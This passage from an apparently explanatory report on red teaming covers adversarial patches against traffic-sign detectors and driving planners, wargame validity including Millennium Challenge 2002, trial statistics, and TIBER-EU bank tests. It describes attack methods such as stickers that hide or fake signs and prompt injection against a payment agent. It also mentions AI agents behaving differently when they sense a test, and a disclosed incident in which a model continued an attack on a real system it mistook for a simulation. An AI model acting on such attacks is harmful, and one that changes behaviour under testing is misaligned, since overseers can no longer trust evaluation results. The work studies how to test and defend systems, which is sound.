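Wang and colleagues then redesigned the stop-sign attacks for the distances at which a missed sign affects braking, and trained the attacks on sign sizes in the proportions a moving car would see, with many small, distant signs and few large ones. For the newer detector at 35 miles per hour, the benchmark score rose from 41% to 62%, while the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose from 0% to 100%.

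These results come from a simulation that deletes detections at random, which treats the frames within each range as independent. Apollo's tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row. If the detector misses half the frames, the chance that it misses all of a given run of six is 1.6% when frames are independent and 50% when they are fully correlated. Real patches may therefore defeat the tracker more often than they do in the simulation.

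### Real cars that remember signs

Tests on real cars have also produced conflicting claims. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, and reports that altered signs fooled the car consistently in real driving. A result from one car does not show whether others share the weakness. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the stop-sign simulations, tested four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States.

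They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using three published attacks. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each sticker against one of two publicly available detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. Some cars recognise only one of the two signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. They tested each combination three times on a rooftop car park, driving at 5 miles per hour.

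Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 failed every time, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The average was 51.6% in the original papers, where researchers had transferred the attacks between academic models.

Both successes behind the 6.7% rate were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and no attack worked on the other three cars, so the rate isn't each car's chance of missing a sign. An attacker who knows this will pick that car and one of the two stickers that work. One of those stickers came from an attack that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. DARPA's assumption in planning SABER that laboratory results are an upper bound therefore doesn't hold for every product, even when the attacker uses a single sticker.

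Wang and colleagues suspected that the low overall rate was related to memory. To test this, they placed a sign in view of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and dropped it only once they had passed its position. An ordinary tracker typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

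Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car can see a sign over *d* metres, travels at speed *v*, and needs *t* seconds to memorise it. The car then has *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to memorise the sign. If the attack works with probability *f*₁ at the first chance, *f*₂ at the second and so on, then

chance of hiding a real sign = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₘ).

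To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed on every attempt, but a single success is enough to make a false sign appear. With five independent attempts and a 50% success rate on each, the attacker would hide a real sign about 3% of the time and make a false one appear about 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to three attacks whose designers had full knowledge of the detector. The average rate of hiding a stop sign fell from 57% to 7% for the first attack, from 48% to 5% for the second, and from 87% to 45% for the third. The designers of the third attack had also made a pattern that fakes a sign. Against detectors it wasn't designed for, this pattern had a calculated success rate of 64%, compared with 12% for their hiding pattern, although a red team that looked only at per-frame rates would have chosen the hiding pattern.

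Memory can't fully explain the failures on the roof, though. The car that both stickers fooled was one of the three that keep signs in memory, while all six attacks failed on the one car without such a memory. The cars must also differ in other ways, perhaps in their cameras or detectors. The formulas multiply probabilities as if the chances were independent, so hiding would be easier than calculated if an attack tended to work at every chance or at none.

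The formulas also imply that the slow speed on the roof helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but only about three at 35. If a car could memorise a sign in one second, and a sticker had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the sticker would succeed about 10% of the time at 5 miles per hour (0.9²²) and 73% at 35 (0.9³). Some of the 28 failures might therefore become successes on a faster road.

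### Brief errors and lasting ones

A brief error has less effect on a car that doesn't commit to the first sign it detects. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated car stop for a sign that wasn't there. They put simulated pedestrians in T-shirts printed with a red camellia that had been altered so that a vision model would take it for a stop sign.

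The flower stopped the car when it was on a signpost, just as a real sign would. It never stopped the car in ten runs when it was on one pedestrian's T-shirt, although the vision model leaned towards classifying it as a stop sign. The T-shirt was too small, and the car stopped when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the flower was as big as a real sign. They then split the flower between two pedestrians of normal size, one slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. The car did not react to the pair when they stood still, but it came to a full stop in up to half of the runs when they walked along with the car and stayed in its view.

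The attack works only on roads where traffic is slow enough for people to keep pace with the car. Ten runs give only a rough success rate. A car that memorised signs might also have stopped for the two standing pedestrians, because a single detection could have been enough to make it stop.

A high success rate may also result from how researchers define success. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports tests of patches against driving planners, models that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions had a 100% success rate against all four planners. But a randomly textured patch also scored 100% against one of them without changing the collision rate. Without this control, the score could have been mistaken for evidence of a dangerous patch.

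Over all the recorded drives, the designed patch reduced one planner's driving performance by at most 3.3%. *Off the Rails* attributes this small effect to the difficulty of making a single patch work in every scene, because digitally altering the images harmed the same planner much more. The result is therefore weak evidence that the planner is robust.

### A robust model in a weak system

Secure components can form a vulnerable system, as in the convoy example with the felled trees. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can also build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. The tracker that kept the simulated car from running stop signs is one such control, though its designers probably weren't thinking of attackers.

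Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks at several points in the software of two small robot vehicles in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, assuming that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle. In one attack, they changed the steering commands after the vision model had produced its output. The vehicle steered badly, and even a perfect vision model would not have prevented this.

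In another attack, they used a projector to put false lane markings on the floor, which also caused large steering errors. A model that detects these lines is correct about what is in the scene, as the drones were when Red's decoys drew them off their route in the swarm wargame.

Nguyen and colleagues also delayed or dropped camera frames, so that the vehicle steered by outdated images. This had little effect on steering at one or two metres per second, but it would matter more at higher speeds. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour moves almost eight metres in half a second, so with a delay that long, even a model that labels every image correctly would give the car outdated information about its surroundings.

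Human operators also limit how well a system performs in a scenario. Suppose the depot's model detects 99% of vans, and its guard can check 20 alerts an hour. A red team sends enough harmless vehicles past the gate to cause 60 alerts an hour, and the guard picks a third of them at random. The chance that the guard checks the thief's van is 0.99 × 1/3, or 33%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that chance, but adding a second guard would double it to 66%.

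A benchmark score applies only to the version that the depot tested. An attacker who has broken into the supplier can tamper with the next update without anyone at the depot noticing. If the depot repeats the benchmark, it may catch a crude change but not a backdoor like the yellow square.

Attackers choose the best route open to them, so a model that resists patches may only make the thief switch to harmless vans or the supplier's password.

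Whether an error causes an accident also depends on the response to it. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on software that steers and brakes for a human driver. They found that timely intervention by the driver or by automatic safety mechanisms was important in preventing accidents. They also found that safety interventions could conflict with one another, which designers needed to resolve. A benchmark that tests each safety mechanism separately would miss such conflicts.

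No published experiments appear to compare a model's benchmark score with the same system's losses to decoys, overloaded operators or compromised suppliers. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. The depot could test two models, one with a much higher benchmark score, against the same red team and see whether the higher-scoring model led to fewer thefts.

### What 168 papers on red teaming cover

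Red teams could look for all these routes, but their publications suggest that they tend to specialise. Sinha and colleagues compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, using a review that several of them did for the Software Engineering Institute. The reviewers recorded which common stages of a red team's work each paper mentioned.

All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None mentioned any of these four stages:

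- pre-engagement, in which the team and its client agree on goals, limits and a threat model
- scanning, in which the team maps the target system
- vulnerability analysis, in which the team works out which weaknesses it could use
- exploiting flaws in ordinary software.

The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none of the 69 described a team that attacked an AI component.

Such complete separation may partly result from how the reviewers sorted the papers. If a paper must attack an AI component to count as AI red teaming, then all 99 describe such an attack by definition. Sinha and colleagues give the totals but not the rules for deciding whether a paper covered a stage. A team may also have done scanning or scoping that its paper doesn't mention, because researchers who publish a new attack on a model have little reason to describe those stages. The comparison is therefore better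 evidence of what the two groups write about than of everything they do.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that network specialists and machine learning specialists tend to lack each other's skills. At the depot, for example, AI specialists might spend a month on a patch and never discover that the maintenance contractor's laptop has a default password.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of team should merge, or at least borrow each other's experts. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI differs so much from ordinary software that computer security methods would hold it back, and that AI flaws need their own reporting centres. They reply that attackers don't care about the distinction and take the easiest path. This is a good argument for testing whole systems together, but it doesn't settle where people should report AI flaws.

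Sinha and colleagues also note that many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied altered images for more than a decade and made little progress against them. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise organisations to surround a model with other defences instead of relying on it to be secure. Only a test that includes those defences can show whether they work.

Majumdar and colleagues take the criticism of model testing further in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They regard red teaming as a critical thinking exercise that should begin before anyone builds the system. They distinguish a micro level, which concerns the model, from a macro level, which covers seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it would ask how people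 might come to rely on the system too much and whether the planned oversight would be practical.

At the depot, a macro-level team might have foreseen the muted alerts before anyone chose a model, and recommended a locked gate instead of a more accurate camera.

Majumdar and colleagues want lawyers, managers, ethicists and specialists in the system's field to examine incentives and organisational structures as well as technology. It is hard to know when to stop such a broad review, which could raise hundreds of concerns without testing any of them. A scenario makes the task manageable because the team has to say which attacker would exploit a weakness and what loss would follow.

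They also observe that much of what people call AI red teaming is testing that software could structure and automate. Component benchmarks are useful for this testing, and automating it gives the human team more time for questions that a program can't answer.

### What component benchmarks do better

Component benchmarks are easier to run than scenario tests, so their results can rest on more data. In their 2023 simulations, Wang and colleagues based each detection rate on at least 400 video frames from a phone, but had only ten simulated drives for each setting. For the later tests on real cars, the researchers had to borrow or rent four vehicles, find an empty roof and wait for sunny afternoons. They could do no more than three runs of each combination, and devised their formulas partly so that others could estimate the effect on a car without having one.

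A benchmark is also easy to repeat. If a supplier updates the depot's model every month, the depot can test each version overnight on the same 10,000 pictures to see whether it is worse than the last. It can't stage a two-week deception of its guards every month, and if it did, the guards would soon learn to expect it. The same pictures allow a fair comparison between two suppliers, whereas in two live exercises the weather, the guards and the red team's skill would all vary.

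Benchmarks also help engineers locate faults. When a car runs a stop sign, the cause could be the detector, the tracker, the planner or the brakes. Wang and colleagues measured detection separately at each distance, where a test of the whole car would have shown only that it stopped. They could therefore explain why the original attacks had failed and then design better ones.

Scenario results depend on the details of the system tested. Changing the tracker settings and braking strength raised the share of runs with violations from zero to half. A measured detection rate, however, can be used to simulate any car with the same detector, as long as the camera and conditions are similar.

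In some systems, the model's output is itself the harm. If a public chatbot gives a customer's address to a stranger, no later safeguard can undo the disclosure, so the benchmark result is close to a measure of the harm. A scenario still has to account for the attacker's access and number of attempts, but it has less of the surrounding system to simulate.

*AI Red Teaming Design Threat Models and Tools*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examines 23 tools for this kind of testing. Eighteen can run tests directly against a model, and five only assist the tester, for example by generating prompts. The survey distinguishes benchmarks from harnesses, which are more flexible frameworks for running tests. A harness suits a red team that wants to turn one step of its own attack path into a repeatable test.

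### Using scenarios and benchmarks together

The stop-sign simulations are an example of combining component benchmarks with scenario tests. Wang and colleagues measured detection rates on real signs and used them as probabilities in a simulated drive. They also used the car's braking distance to decide the distances at which a better attack had to work.

The depot could do the same for a thief who comes on foot in a patched jacket. A guard needs 40 seconds to reach the fuel tank, and the thief walks at 1.5 metres per second, so an alert is useful only if he is at least 60 metres from the tank. The depot should therefore benchmark the model on pictures of people at least that far away. Including closer pictures would raise the model's average score without giving the guard more time.

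Volunteers in the jacket then walk towards the tank 100 times, and in 30 of those walks the software raises no alert before they reach the 60-metre line. By counting walks instead of frames, the depot avoids having to guess how far the frames are correlated. It also times the guards in drills and finds that they respond too late to 20% of alerts. The thief succeeds if there is no alert, or if there is one and the guard is late:

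0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.44.

A supplier offers a better model, which fails to raise an alert in only 10 of 100 walks. The depot can calculate how much this model would help, first with attentive guards and then with guards who, after two weeks of false alarms, respond too late to 80% of alerts.

| | Present model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Guards respond too late to 20% of alerts | 44% | 28% |
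| Guards respond too late to 80% of alerts | 86% | 82% |

The better model reduces the thief's chance of success by 16 percentage points if the guards are alert, but by only 4 if he has first worn them down with false alarms. A thief with two weeks to spare will do that, so the depot should deal with the false alarms before it pays for the model.

The benchmark also needs revising. The 30 failures in 100 walks came from a jacket that may have been designed for close range. The redesigned stop-sign attacks were far more effective than the originals, so the depot should ask its red team for a pattern that works beyond 60 metres and repeat the walks. It could also test the software on recordings of vans that turn round at the gate and vans that stop beside the tank, a test that the original set of pictures lacked. If the software could tell these apart, the guards would get fewer alerts and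 have less reason to mute them.

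## How much the results prove

A successful attack in an exercise proves that a weakness exists, at least in the version of the system the red team attacked and with the access it had. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the defences are good, because an attacker with more time, skill or luck might succeed.

Suppose a bank's fraud filter holds suspicious payments, and an AI agent reads the customers' explanations and releases the payments it classifies as honest. A regulator has to decide whether to approve the agent. A red team writes ten false explanations for fraudulent payments. If one of them works, the regulator knows that a false explanation can fool the agent, but if all ten fail, it still doesn't know whether a different one would work.

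Even when an attack succeeds, what it proves depends on the conditions of the test. A red team that started with a clerk's password has shown what a thief could do with that password, but the regulator still has to find out how a thief would get one. An attack that was worked out on paper but never carried out is even weaker evidence.

Before relying on any result, the regulator should ask whether the exercise measures security, whether the attack caused the outcome, whether the result would hold elsewhere, and whether there were enough trials. Social scientists call these construct, internal, external and statistical validity.

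### Does the exercise measure security?

The bank's red team might count how many fraudulent payments the agent releases, but that count would not include 5,000 honest payments that an attacker makes the agent hold on payday. A score can also combine several measures. In DARPA's SABER, an attack that takes fewer resources scores higher even if it does no more damage.

When people judge the outcome, it also depends on what they want. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) describes a Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway in which several Japanese carriers sank. The umpires didn't want to offend the officers who had planned the battle, so they cancelled the sinkings. Japan then lost carriers in the real battle. One accurate game doesn't prove that wargames predict battles, but the planners could have examined the warning with almost no effort.

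Adjudicators can be biased even when they aren't afraid of anyone. In *Article Review 157*, a review of wargaming research, Tecott (2022) points out that they often work under time pressure, out of the players' sight, and with their own teaching or research goals. They therefore sometimes steer a game where they want without acknowledging it. At the bank, a judge who works for the agent's supplier might rule that a doubtful release was an ordinary mistake rather than a successful attack.

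### Did the attack cause the outcome?

Suppose the red team submits 100 fraudulent payments with a prompt injection in the explanations, and the agent releases 12 of them. The team then submits another 100 similar payments with ordinary false explanations, and the agent releases nine. The estimated effect of the injection is therefore three percentage points, not 12. With so few payments, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +11 points, so the injection may have had no effect. The bank still has a problem, because the agent releases some fraudulent payments even when the explanations are ordinary false ones.

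Runs without the attack are called control runs. The organisers should choose randomly which payments get the injection, or the harder cases may end up in one group. Researchers can use the same method in wargames. Tecott suggests running a game several times and changing one element of the scenario or one inject to isolate its effect.

Wargamers have been slow to adopt such methods. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer write in *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021) that the immersive nature of wargames and the guild-like communities around them have often resisted advances in social science. Control also trades off against realism. A facilitator who improvises a phone call from an angry customer makes the game more absorbing but harder to compare with other groups' games, which won't include the same call.

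### Would the result hold elsewhere?

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend wargames for studying rare events and decisions that researchers can seldom observe. According to Tecott's review, they see the main advantage as ecological validity, or how closely behaviour in a test resembles behaviour in the real world. A wargame immerses its players in a situation where they interact and face the consequences of their choices, and the players can be people who resemble real decision-makers.

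Tecott agrees that this may make wargames more realistic than surveys, but doubts that it makes them realistic enough. A player who loses a simulated city is not under the same stress as a leader who might lose a real one. The result may also depend on which crisis the scenario uses, and the people playing Red may misunderstand how the real adversary thinks.

Not all of these doubts apply equally to AI systems. The bank can test the same agent it will use, but its clerks know that nobody will lose real money. They may approve a doubtful payment because it doesn't matter, or check every payment twice because their manager is watching. An AI agent can also react to signs of a test. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a model mistook a real system for a simulation and continued its attack. A model that makes the opposite mistake might behave more cautiously in use than in a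 test.

The skill of the red team matters just as much. Even if the agent resisted every attack that machine learning researchers tried, former fraudsters might know an excuse that works.

According to Tecott, Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think wargames are better for explaining outcomes than for predicting them. Tecott replies that understanding the causes of behaviour should make it easier to predict, at least in terms of probability, and that researchers could revise their estimates by repeating a well-designed game. Both points help with the bank's exercise. If seven of ten clerks approve a fraudulent payment because the agent has marked it "checked", the 70% figure may not hold at another branch, but clerks there probably also tend to trust the mark, and the bank can look for that habit.

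### Are there enough trials?

Suppose the red team makes ten independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If an attack fails in all ten trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%. At that rate, a thief who made three attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time.

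| Independent attempts, all failed | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For 30 or more attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Software can make 299 attempts overnight, but people running a live exercise would struggle to make 30.

Success rates estimated from a few attempts are also imprecise. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 11% and 60%. The later version completed it in six of ten, which is compatible with a rate between 31% and 83%. The two ranges overlap so much that chance could explain the difference.

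The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose five red teams each make 20 attempts on the bank's agent, and all 100 fail. A team tends to repeat its own ideas, so its attempts resemble one another. If *m* is the number of attempts per team and *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts by the same team, the effective number of attempts is roughly

total attempts / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

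With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.5, the effective sample size is 100/10.5, or about 9.5, so the hundred failures provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. The organisers can't estimate *ρ* from these results because every attempt had the same outcome. They would have to judge it from how much the teams' methods differed.

Further statistical analysis can't make up for a sample that wasn't random. In the drone-swarm wargame, ten of 21 attacks succeeded at least in part, and a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from about 28% to 68%. But Red invented those attacks. If it had added ten that were sure to fail, the success rate would have fallen from 48% to 32% without any change in Blue's defences. The interval would be meaningful only if Red had picked the 21 attacks at random from a known population.

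### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise to test new ways of commanding forces, but restricted the red team so heavily that people disagreed about what the result meant. The organisers of an AI exercise can make the same mistakes. US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August with 13,500 personnel. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the forces of Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf.

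According to the National Security Archive (2024), Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated a simulated US Navy battle group in ten minutes. The organisers suspended the game, restored Blue's ships and resumed play.

Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), gives two counts of the damage. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the results of the simulation and concluded that Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The exercise's control group ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says the group reached its figure by working out how many ships Blue needed to continue.

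The simulation had also made mistakes in Red's favour. Because of a software fault, Blue's defences couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer recounted without the hits from these missiles, Blue's losses fell by just one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, which showed that the fault hadn't decided the battle. But Joint Forces Command identified other problems, including Blue ships that the simulation had placed unrealistically close to Red, so the first defeat wasn't a clean result either.

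Van Riper listed the limits on Red and rated how much each would harm the assessment of the new methods.

| Limit on Red | Organisers' reason | Van Riper's rating of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks between 9 pm and 9 am, except in response to Blue | Too few staff for round-the-clock play | Significant |
| No mines or missile attacks while Blue's forces moved into the Gulf | Blue couldn't revise its orders before the exercise began | Moderate |
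| No strategy of concealing how Red's political leader and military commander were related | Too few US officials to respond | Significant |
| No shooting down of an airliner carrying Blue's troops or supplies | A computer was already processing Blue's deployment | Moderate to significant |

The night rules changed twice in two days. The final version allowed Blue's land forces, but not Red's, to start a fight at night. From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces through Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The organisers explained that Blue hadn't yet created the conditions for its landings and that the simulation had to match the live events. After that, in Van Riper's view, Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think and adapt.

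Blue also used weapons that didn't exist. Van Riper calculated that Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from the apparent success of Blue's missile defence.

He was an aggrieved participant and called his ratings subjective. But he rated some problems as minor, such as the one-sided simulated news coverage, so his list is more useful than a general complaint that the game was rigged.

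### The organisers' defence

General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, answered the critics at a press briefing. In the transcript, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he insists that the event was mainly an experiment, which tests ideas for the future, rather than an exercise, which measures how well troops use existing methods. He says the opposing force could think freely but always had to act within constraints, because time was limited, the services needed some of their ships and aircraft for real operations, and live troops can't start again as easily as icons on a screen.

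General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it made no sense to lose on the first day and then do nothing for 13 more. Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) reports that Pace considered the money well spent, while Van Riper said he had quit midway in frustration.

Pace's argument is a good reason to restart. Some of the later results also didn't depend on the opponent being free to act. Kernan reported that the Blue commander could plan operations from an aircraft and was out of contact for only about 15 minutes while moving to a ship. A scripted enemy is enough to test that, unless the test has to include radio jamming.

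But beating a scripted enemy can't show that the new methods would defeat a real one. Joint Forces Command later accepted in its own report that it had limited Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", which guaranteed Blue's victory. Kernan was more careful than some of his colleagues. He put forward only two of the four main concepts and said the other two needed more work.

The organisers could have avoided much of the dispute by recording the first result, announcing the new limits and reporting the restart separately as a second trial. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that teachers have used the exercise for over a decade as an example of how not to run a wargame, though Anderson had been on the red team himself.

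An AI supplier can restrict a red team in much the same way. It might forbid attacks on the training data because a new release is due on Monday. That may be reasonable, but the supplier then can't claim that its training data withstood an attack.

### Inconsistent practice in AI red teaming

Organisers of AI exercises have often reported too little for anyone to answer the four questions. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming cases in 2024, and only three had led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. Developers often didn't explain how they had fixed the problems, so readers couldn't tell whether the fixes worked. All six exercises found problems, and none ended in a decision not to release the model. This doesn't prove that the developers ignored the results, since they may have fixed the problems, but readers can't tell from the published information.

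Crowd workers and conference visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers reported six or seven months of red teaming before release. A report that nothing was found therefore means something very different depending on which kind of team made it.

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers. They separated harms that almost everyone would condemn, such as leaking private data, from harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with disputed harms and 19 only with undisputed ones. For disputed harms, the success rate depends partly on the judge's values. In some papers the assumed attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could poison the training data.

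*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", or measures that reassure people without protecting them. But in every case the paper examined, red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The paper proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version they tested, what resources the red team had, and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

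Later evidence on whether practice has improved is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues published their attempts, successes and threshold for success, and AISI disclosed the conditions that made Zero Energy easier to attack, but the slides from the drone-swarm wargame leave most rulings unexplained. These examples come from different kinds of work, so they can't establish a trend. Someone could test for one by applying the questions Feffer and colleagues proposed to a random selection of exercises from 2024 and 2026.

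### How European authorities test banks

European financial authorities already have a detailed procedure for scenario-based tests of banks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming, sets out how outside specialists attack a bank's live systems, including its staff and procedures. EU law requires significant banks to undergo such tests at least every three years (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025).

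Two groups share the work of a white cell. A small control team inside the bank manages the test, and a test manager from the authority checks that it follows the rules. The blue team is everyone else at the bank, and nobody tells them about the test. In the invented bank, the test would run as follows:

1. **Scope.** Within six months of the authority's written notice, the control team lists the bank's critical functions and the systems behind them. It sets at least one "flag" for each system, an objective that the red team must try to reach. For the payment agent, the flag might be the release of a marked payment of one euro.
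2. **Threat intelligence.** Over about four to six weeks, an outside company studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios. The control team chooses at least three. One of these may involve an attack that nobody has seen yet.
3. **Attack plan.** The red team takes two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into attack paths, which the control team and the test manager approve.
4. **Attack.** The red team has at least 12 weeks. It may change its methods when something fails, and the control team can stop the test if it threatens real damage.
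5. **Comparison.** The red team reports within four weeks. The blue team, which now learns about the test, matches its own records to the red team's actions, and the two teams go through the attack together.
6. **Repair.** The bank writes a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The authority then signs an attestation that the test followed the framework.

If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a clerk's password, and must record this. Suppose the red team spends six weeks trying to steal a password, gives up, receives one and then gets the marked payment released. The test has shown that someone with a clerk's password can misuse the agent, but not that an outsider can steal the money. The record prevents whoever writes the summary from claiming that an outsider can. The framework also prohibits leg-ups that hand over the flag or switch off security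 controls.

Secrecy largely prevents people and AI systems from behaving differently because they know they are being tested. Clerks treat the red team's payments like any others, and an AI agent on a live system has few artificial clues that it is in a test. The scope, flags and plan are also fixed in advance, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards.

However, a typical test has only one red team, and the procedure doesn't require control runs. The "replay exercise" is a joint review of the attack, not a repeat of it, so if the bank fixes the agent badly, it might not find out for years. The attestation confirms that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure. The ECB says that the test has no pass or fail result and gives only a snapshot.

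That snapshot may be out of date by the time anyone sees it. If each stage takes as long as the framework suggests, a test lasts more than a year, and a supplier that updates the payment agent every month would have replaced the tested version many times by then. The bank would need to repeat at least the successful attacks on each new version.

### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy for a weak result takes time, money or some of the exercise's freedom.

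| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and success criteria fixed beforehand | Organisers changing the rules to get the result they want | Less freedom to follow up surprises |
| Independent judges | Biased rulings | Fees, and judges who know the system less well |
| Several red teams | One team's blind spots | Roughly one more budget per team |
| Control runs without an attack | Blaming the attack for ordinary failures | Up to twice as many runs |
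| Repeated attacks after fixes | False confidence in a repair | Access to the red team and the system for longer |
| Full reporting | Claims that outsiders can't check | Staff time, and some help to attackers |

Under fixed rules, the organisers can still let the red team try a new idea, and can report the result separately from the planned attacks. For rulings on paper, two judges can decide independently and publish how often they disagreed, which shows readers how much the total depends on opinion.

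Several red teams can also help estimate how many weaknesses remain. Biologists use a similar method to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses in the bank's system and a second, working separately, finds ten, of which six were also on the first team's list. The second team found six of the first team's 12, or half. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total:

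12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams found 16 weaknesses, so about four remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones. Even so, a small overlap between the lists is a useful sign that neither team has come close to finding everything.

Repeating an attack can provide good evidence about whether a repair worked. If a false explanation fooled the agent in 30% of runs before the fix and in none of ten afterwards, the chance of that result would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, if the fix had no effect. The red team should then adapt the explanation and test again, because a fix that blocks only the exact wording would pass the first test, but a thief would quickly get round it.

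Full reporting is the easiest remedy for most organisers, though it conflicts with secrecy. Van Riper's report on Millennium Challenge was declassified only in 2024, almost 22 years after he wrote it, and until then outsiders couldn't examine his table of ship losses. Organisers can usually report which version was tested, what access and how much time the red team had, every rule change, and the number of attempts, including failures. They can withhold the details of an attack until the weakness is fixed. Feffer and colleagues add that reports should name the important risks the team knowingly left untested. They also consider it fairly safe to publish costs, which would help others plan similar tests.

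### What an authority can approve

A regulator or military authority can base different claims on each format, provided that the organisers have reported the conditions.

| Format | Claim it can support | Claim that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paper wargame | The designers have no planned answer to certain plausible attacks | The attacks would work, or the planned defences would stop them |
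| Tabletop discussion | The organisation lacks a named decision-maker, a record or a working contact | Staff could carry out the plan under pressure |
| Live exercise | The system failed or kept working against these attacks, at this site and with these operators | It would withstand other attackers, places or versions |
| Simulated environment | A tested attack succeeds at a measured rate, within a stated interval, against this version | The rate would be the same with real staff and an attacker who adapts |

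Refusing approval therefore requires different evidence from granting it. If the red team gets the bank's agent to release a large fraudulent payment even once under realistic conditions, the regulator has enough evidence to refuse approval until the bank fixes the weakness. If 299 independent attempts fail, this doesn't prove that the agent is safe, but the regulator could approve it for payments of up to 200 euros, require a clerk to check anything larger, and make the approval expire when the supplier changes the model.
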